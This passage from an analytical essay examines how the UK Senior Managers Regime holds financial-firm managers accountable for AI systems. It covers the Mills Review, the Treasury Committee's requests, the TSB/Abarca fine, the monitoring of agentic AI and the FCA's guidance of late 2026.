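Mills thinks the regime works well at the first three levels. Accountability may require people to challenge what the AI recommends, but it is still clear who made the decision. At level 4, oversight becomes harder, and at level 5 firms will probably struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The two main reasons he gives are that these systems are increasingly opaque and that a model's performance can drift after the firm has tested it. Outside suppliers make both problems worse, because a manager may be accountable for changes that somebody else controls.

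In the bank's case, an underwriter who reads the model's recommendation and then makes the decision is at level 3. At level 4, the underwriter might authorise several hundred refusals a day and have little time to question any of them. At level 5, the system would refuse applicants by itself, perhaps adjusting its own criteria within limits, while staff monitored the overall figures. The head of lending would be accountable at all three levels, but would have fewer chances to notice a problem at each successive level.

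Many lenders automated routine loan decisions long before they used AI. Mills addresses this by distinguishing autonomy from automation. He says that if a firm adds AI to a process that was already automatic, such as assessing a loan application, the human role has not changed and the effect on autonomy is limited. That is true, but it may understate the change. If a bank replaces a short list of scoring rules that a manager could read in an afternoon with a model that nobody can fully explain, the manager's job becomes harder even though no employee has given up a decision.

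Mills also seems unsure how serious the strain is. In his summary of the regime, accountability "remains clear" even at level 5 and is only harder to exercise. Elsewhere he warns that without guidance there could be a gap in the regulator's ability to identify "a de facto responsible party". Both can be true, because a Statement of Responsibilities will always have a name on it, but the person named may have had no practical way of controlling the system. Geale's assurance that the buck stops with an individual addresses whether someone is named, but not whether that person could control the system.

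Mills suggests the strain might also ease, because future models could be easier to explain and better checks before and after launch could help senior managers keep control, including over models from suppliers. He therefore recommends that the FCA track how far firms move along the spectrum, clarify how the regime applies, and use what its supervisors find to decide whether to adapt the regime. He expects "certain frameworks" to need adapting as systems move beyond level 4, but does not say whether the Senior Managers Regime is one of them.

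The law firm A&O Shearman inferred from this that the regime would not change, but expected the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Firms had told Mills that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make them more confident about using such systems. Most respondents to DP5/22 had asked for similar guidance more than three years earlier.

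## The dispute over what reasonable steps mean for AI

Many lawyers and firms accept that AI does not require a new senior manager role, but say existing senior managers cannot tell what the law expects of them. The guidance on reasonable steps does not settle what a manager should do about a system that makes its own decisions, keeps changing after the firm approves it, or belongs to another company.

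### The Treasury Committee's request

MPs on the Treasury Committee took up this complaint in January 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, concluding that the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to the law firm RPC's *AI in financial services*, about three quarters of firms were using AI, and the MPs worried about opaque decisions in credit and insurance. Senior managers need to show that they understood and controlled what their firm was doing, which is difficult if nobody can explain an AI system's output.

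The Committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of AI tools, especially harm to consumers. It also appears to have heard, as Addleshaw Goddard noted, that uncertainty about personal liability was discouraging some firms from using AI. An unclear standard can therefore hurt customers, because cautious managers may reject useful tools and careless ones may accept a supplier's marketing as sufficient evidence.

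The MPs asked the FCA to publish, by the end of 2026, "comprehensive, practical guidance" on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. In practice, the level of assurance is how much evidence a manager needs, before and after launch, that a system works. A week later, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts were making similar calls.

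A select committee cannot give orders to a regulator. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury all rejected the "wait and see" criticism in replies the Committee published in April, according to Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. The FCA said its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was changing so fast. But it agreed to share examples of best practice, as Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported. In June it promised examples on governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026).

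Some in the industry preferred this to formal guidance. The law firm Linklaters argued that new AI guidelines would overlap with existing rules, and that firms would in effect have to treat them as rules too. According to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some of the industry body's members saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others feared that any clarification would become prescriptive rules. Linklaters is probably right that few firms would ignore a guideline, but without guidance, managers have to guess what an investigator will consider reasonable several years later.

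### How much a manager has to understand

Few senior managers could explain how a large language model produces its output, and the FCA probably does not expect them to, because its supervisors would ask about controls and results rather than code. A more plausible standard is that managers should know what the firm uses the system for, how staff tested it, where it tends to go wrong and who would notice a failure.

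Addleshaw Goddard reached a similar view from past enforcement cases about computer systems. It thinks managers must consider the case for using a tool, understand what it depends on, examine how staff prepared and tested it, take care when approving it, and then check how well it performs. A manager with competent staff could do all of this without being a specialist.

Reasonable steps are harder to define when a manager cannot get the information needed to assess an AI tool. Training and expert advice take time and money, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that detailed checks are realistic for some proprietary tools. The FCA could treat refusing every opaque tool as the reasonable step, but firms would then have to give up many products that work well. If it accepted opacity as an excuse, managers would be safer the less they knew. A sensible middle course is to require more evidence when the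 stakes are higher. A manager could accept an opaque tool for summarising meetings but insist on much better evidence before using one to refuse insurance claims.

*AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by another law firm, BCLP, understood the FCA's David Geale to mean that explainability was non-negotiable, particularly where decisions affect consumers or market integrity. Taken literally, this would rule out any model whose internal workings nobody can follow. Many opaque models could meet a less demanding version, which would require a lender to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal and check that those reasons are genuine. The lender could, for instance, change the income on an old application and see whether the model's decision changed as expected.

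Even managers who understand a risk may not know whether they are allowed to accept it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the hypothetical example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot. The manager has heard that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limits in the technology, and the manager's firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. Average processing times fall from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as they would have without the tool. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

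FCA guidance on the Conduct Rules emphasises personal culpability, including whether the person acted deliberately and whether their conduct fell below a reasonable standard. The manager deliberately launched the tool but did not intend the harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules.

I would expect the answer to depend on facts that the example leaves out.

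If the firm handles 10,000 cases a month, 5% is 500 people a month. A manager who learned of the failures from reports within a fortnight and then paused the tool would have a far better defence than one who learned of them a year later from the Financial Ombudsman Service. The defence would also depend on whether staff could have predicted which cases were risky and kept those for a human.

### Models that change after approval

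In January 2026 the FCA asked what reasonable steps mean for a model that updates weekly. A manager normally approves a system based on tests, which apply only to the version tested. If a full set of tests takes six weeks and the supplier changes the model every week, the firm will never be running a fully tested version.

A firm could ask the supplier to freeze the version or give notice of changes. It could also run each new version on a few thousand past cases and block the update if the results changed too much, or try the new version on a small share of customers first. None of these fully solves the problem, because a frozen model may miss security fixes and testing on past cases only catches the kinds of problem those cases contain.

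A manager who set up good checks of this sort could reasonably claim to have controlled the model without examining each update. But someone has to choose the limits for those checks. If a lender normally refuses 20% of applicants and an update raises that to 21%, the extra 100 refusals in every 10,000 applications might be noise or might be wrongful. An investigator who already knows about the harm will spot the warning more easily than the manager did.

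AI Standards Lab, responding to a Financial Stability Board consultation, warned that a flawed model update could reach hundreds of institutions at once, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world in 2024. No manager at a single bank could prevent that, but a manager could make sure that the bank had a way to switch the model off and enough trained staff to take over the model's most urgent decisions.

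### Suppliers and the fine on Carlos Abarca

The FCA acknowledges that suppliers make a manager's job harder. After talking to around 140 firms during 2025, it said the firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA published the findings without adding new expectations.

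The Treasury Committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation lets regulators oversee a supplier directly if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury said in April it expected to make its first decisions during the year. This would help with outages, but regulators overseeing a cloud company's resilience would not check whether a particular lender's model treats applicants fairly.

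The most useful precedent on suppliers is TSB's 2018 IT migration, which did not involve AI. In April that year, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish banking group. The data moved across successfully, but the platform immediately had serious technical problems, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined it £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620.

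The PRA found that Abarca had broken the Conduct Rule on taking reasonable steps to make sure his part of the business complied with regulation. TSB had not properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work as the project went on, and Abarca had not made sure that it did so or that it got enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform. SABIS depended on many other suppliers, and some of its assurances about them described what they expected to do, not what they had shown they could do.

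Much of this also applies to AI. If a supplier tells the head of lending that its model is unbiased, the manager should ask what the supplier tested and whether the test data resembled the firm's applicants, and ask again when the model or its use changes. The chain of suppliers matters too, because the company selling a lending tool may have built it on another company's model, which may run on a third company's computers.

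The Abarca case is less helpful on what counts as enough evidence. TSB could have delayed its launch until SABIS was ready, and once the platform failed, customers noticed very quickly. A biased lending model can appear to work well for months. Engineers can also test whether a platform copes with the expected number of customers, but there is no agreed pass mark for fairness or for the accuracy of a chatbot's advice. TSB was also dealing with a sister company, while a small lender may have no way to make a large AI company answer its questions. The case does not establish whether the lender must then refuse to use that company's product.

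Abarca also settled with the PRA, which reduced his fine by 30%. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' penalties, therefore never considered whether the PRA had set the right standard.

### Agents that act without case-by-case review

Agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. The law firm Freshfields (2026) read much of the Mills Review as preparation for a future in which people delegate tasks to AI instead of just getting help from it. The Conduct Rule on delegation concerns delegation to people, so it does not cover an AI agent directly, but it is a reasonable guide. A manager following it would check that the agent was fit for the task, limit what it could do, and monitor the results.

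Monitoring an AI agent's results is hard when there are many of them. Suppose a bank's agent settles 3,000 complaints a day and gets three badly wrong. If staff review 100 cases a day at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding a bad one on the first day. After a week the chance is about 50%, and by then the agent has mishandled 21 complaints. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day would raise the first-day chance to about 70% but cost ten times as much. The Committee's phrase "level of assurance" covers this choice of how many cases to review, and a manager would want to know the FCA's view of it before something goes wrong.

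The bank could limit the potential harm by capping the payments an AI agent can make, sending complaints from vulnerable customers to staff, and keeping a record of every step. These controls do not require anyone to review each case, and a manager who had none of them would struggle to defend the decision to launch.

Some risks from AI agents are beyond any one manager's control. The Bank of England is working on simulations of AI trading agents to see when they might all behave alike and make a market shock worse, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Even if every firm's agent stayed within sensible limits, their combined selling could cause a crash, and penalising individual managers would do little to prevent it.

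### Whether anyone has faced a penalty over AI

Lawyers still mostly treat penalties for AI failures as something to come. In July 2025, Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* said FCA enforcement would probably rest on breaches of existing obligations such as governance and oversight. In early 2026, Addleshaw Goddard was still relying on cases decided mainly before AI. By October, lawyers were warning of a supervisory and enforcement crackdown on failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

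This suggests, but does not prove, that no senior manager has yet faced a public sanction over AI. Even if none has, that would not mean managers have behaved well. Abarca was fined five years after TSB's failed migration, so a case about an AI system that failed in 2025 might not become public until around 2030.

### What the FCA published in October and November 2026

The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which sets out good practice and areas for improvement. It drew them from its supervision, its contact with industry and its schemes to help firms test AI. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’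 on AI providers* (2026) reported that the FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers.

Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, said firms needed clear accountability and insurers needed different controls for different uses of AI.

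In November, however, David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the paper shed little light on what the regulator expects. The paper's format supports his criticism. Its examples of good and poor practice show managers which approaches are acceptable and which to avoid, but most firms will be somewhere in between. For example, a manager deciding whether to review 100 complaints or 1,000 needs to know the minimum the regulator will accept.

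On 24 November, six days after Rundle's article, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Including technology companies makes sense because they often control how an agent behaves. But the Senior Managers Regime applies to financial firms, so a technology company outside it has no senior manager for the FCA to penalise. If its agent harms a bank's customers, personal liability remains with managers at the bank.

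The FCA has met the Committee's deadline and addressed both subjects the Committee raised, and examples are a practical way to help firms. They only partly provide comprehensive guidance on the assurance that senior managers need, which is unsurprising because the FCA told MPs in April that it was avoiding traditional guidance. The examples may still affect how investigators judge managers. A manager who repeats a published example of poor practice will find it hard to argue that their steps were reasonable, and Latham & Watkins is already advising firms to check themselves against the list. Linklaters' prediction that firms would treat AI guidelines as rules looks sound, even though the FCA chose a softer format.
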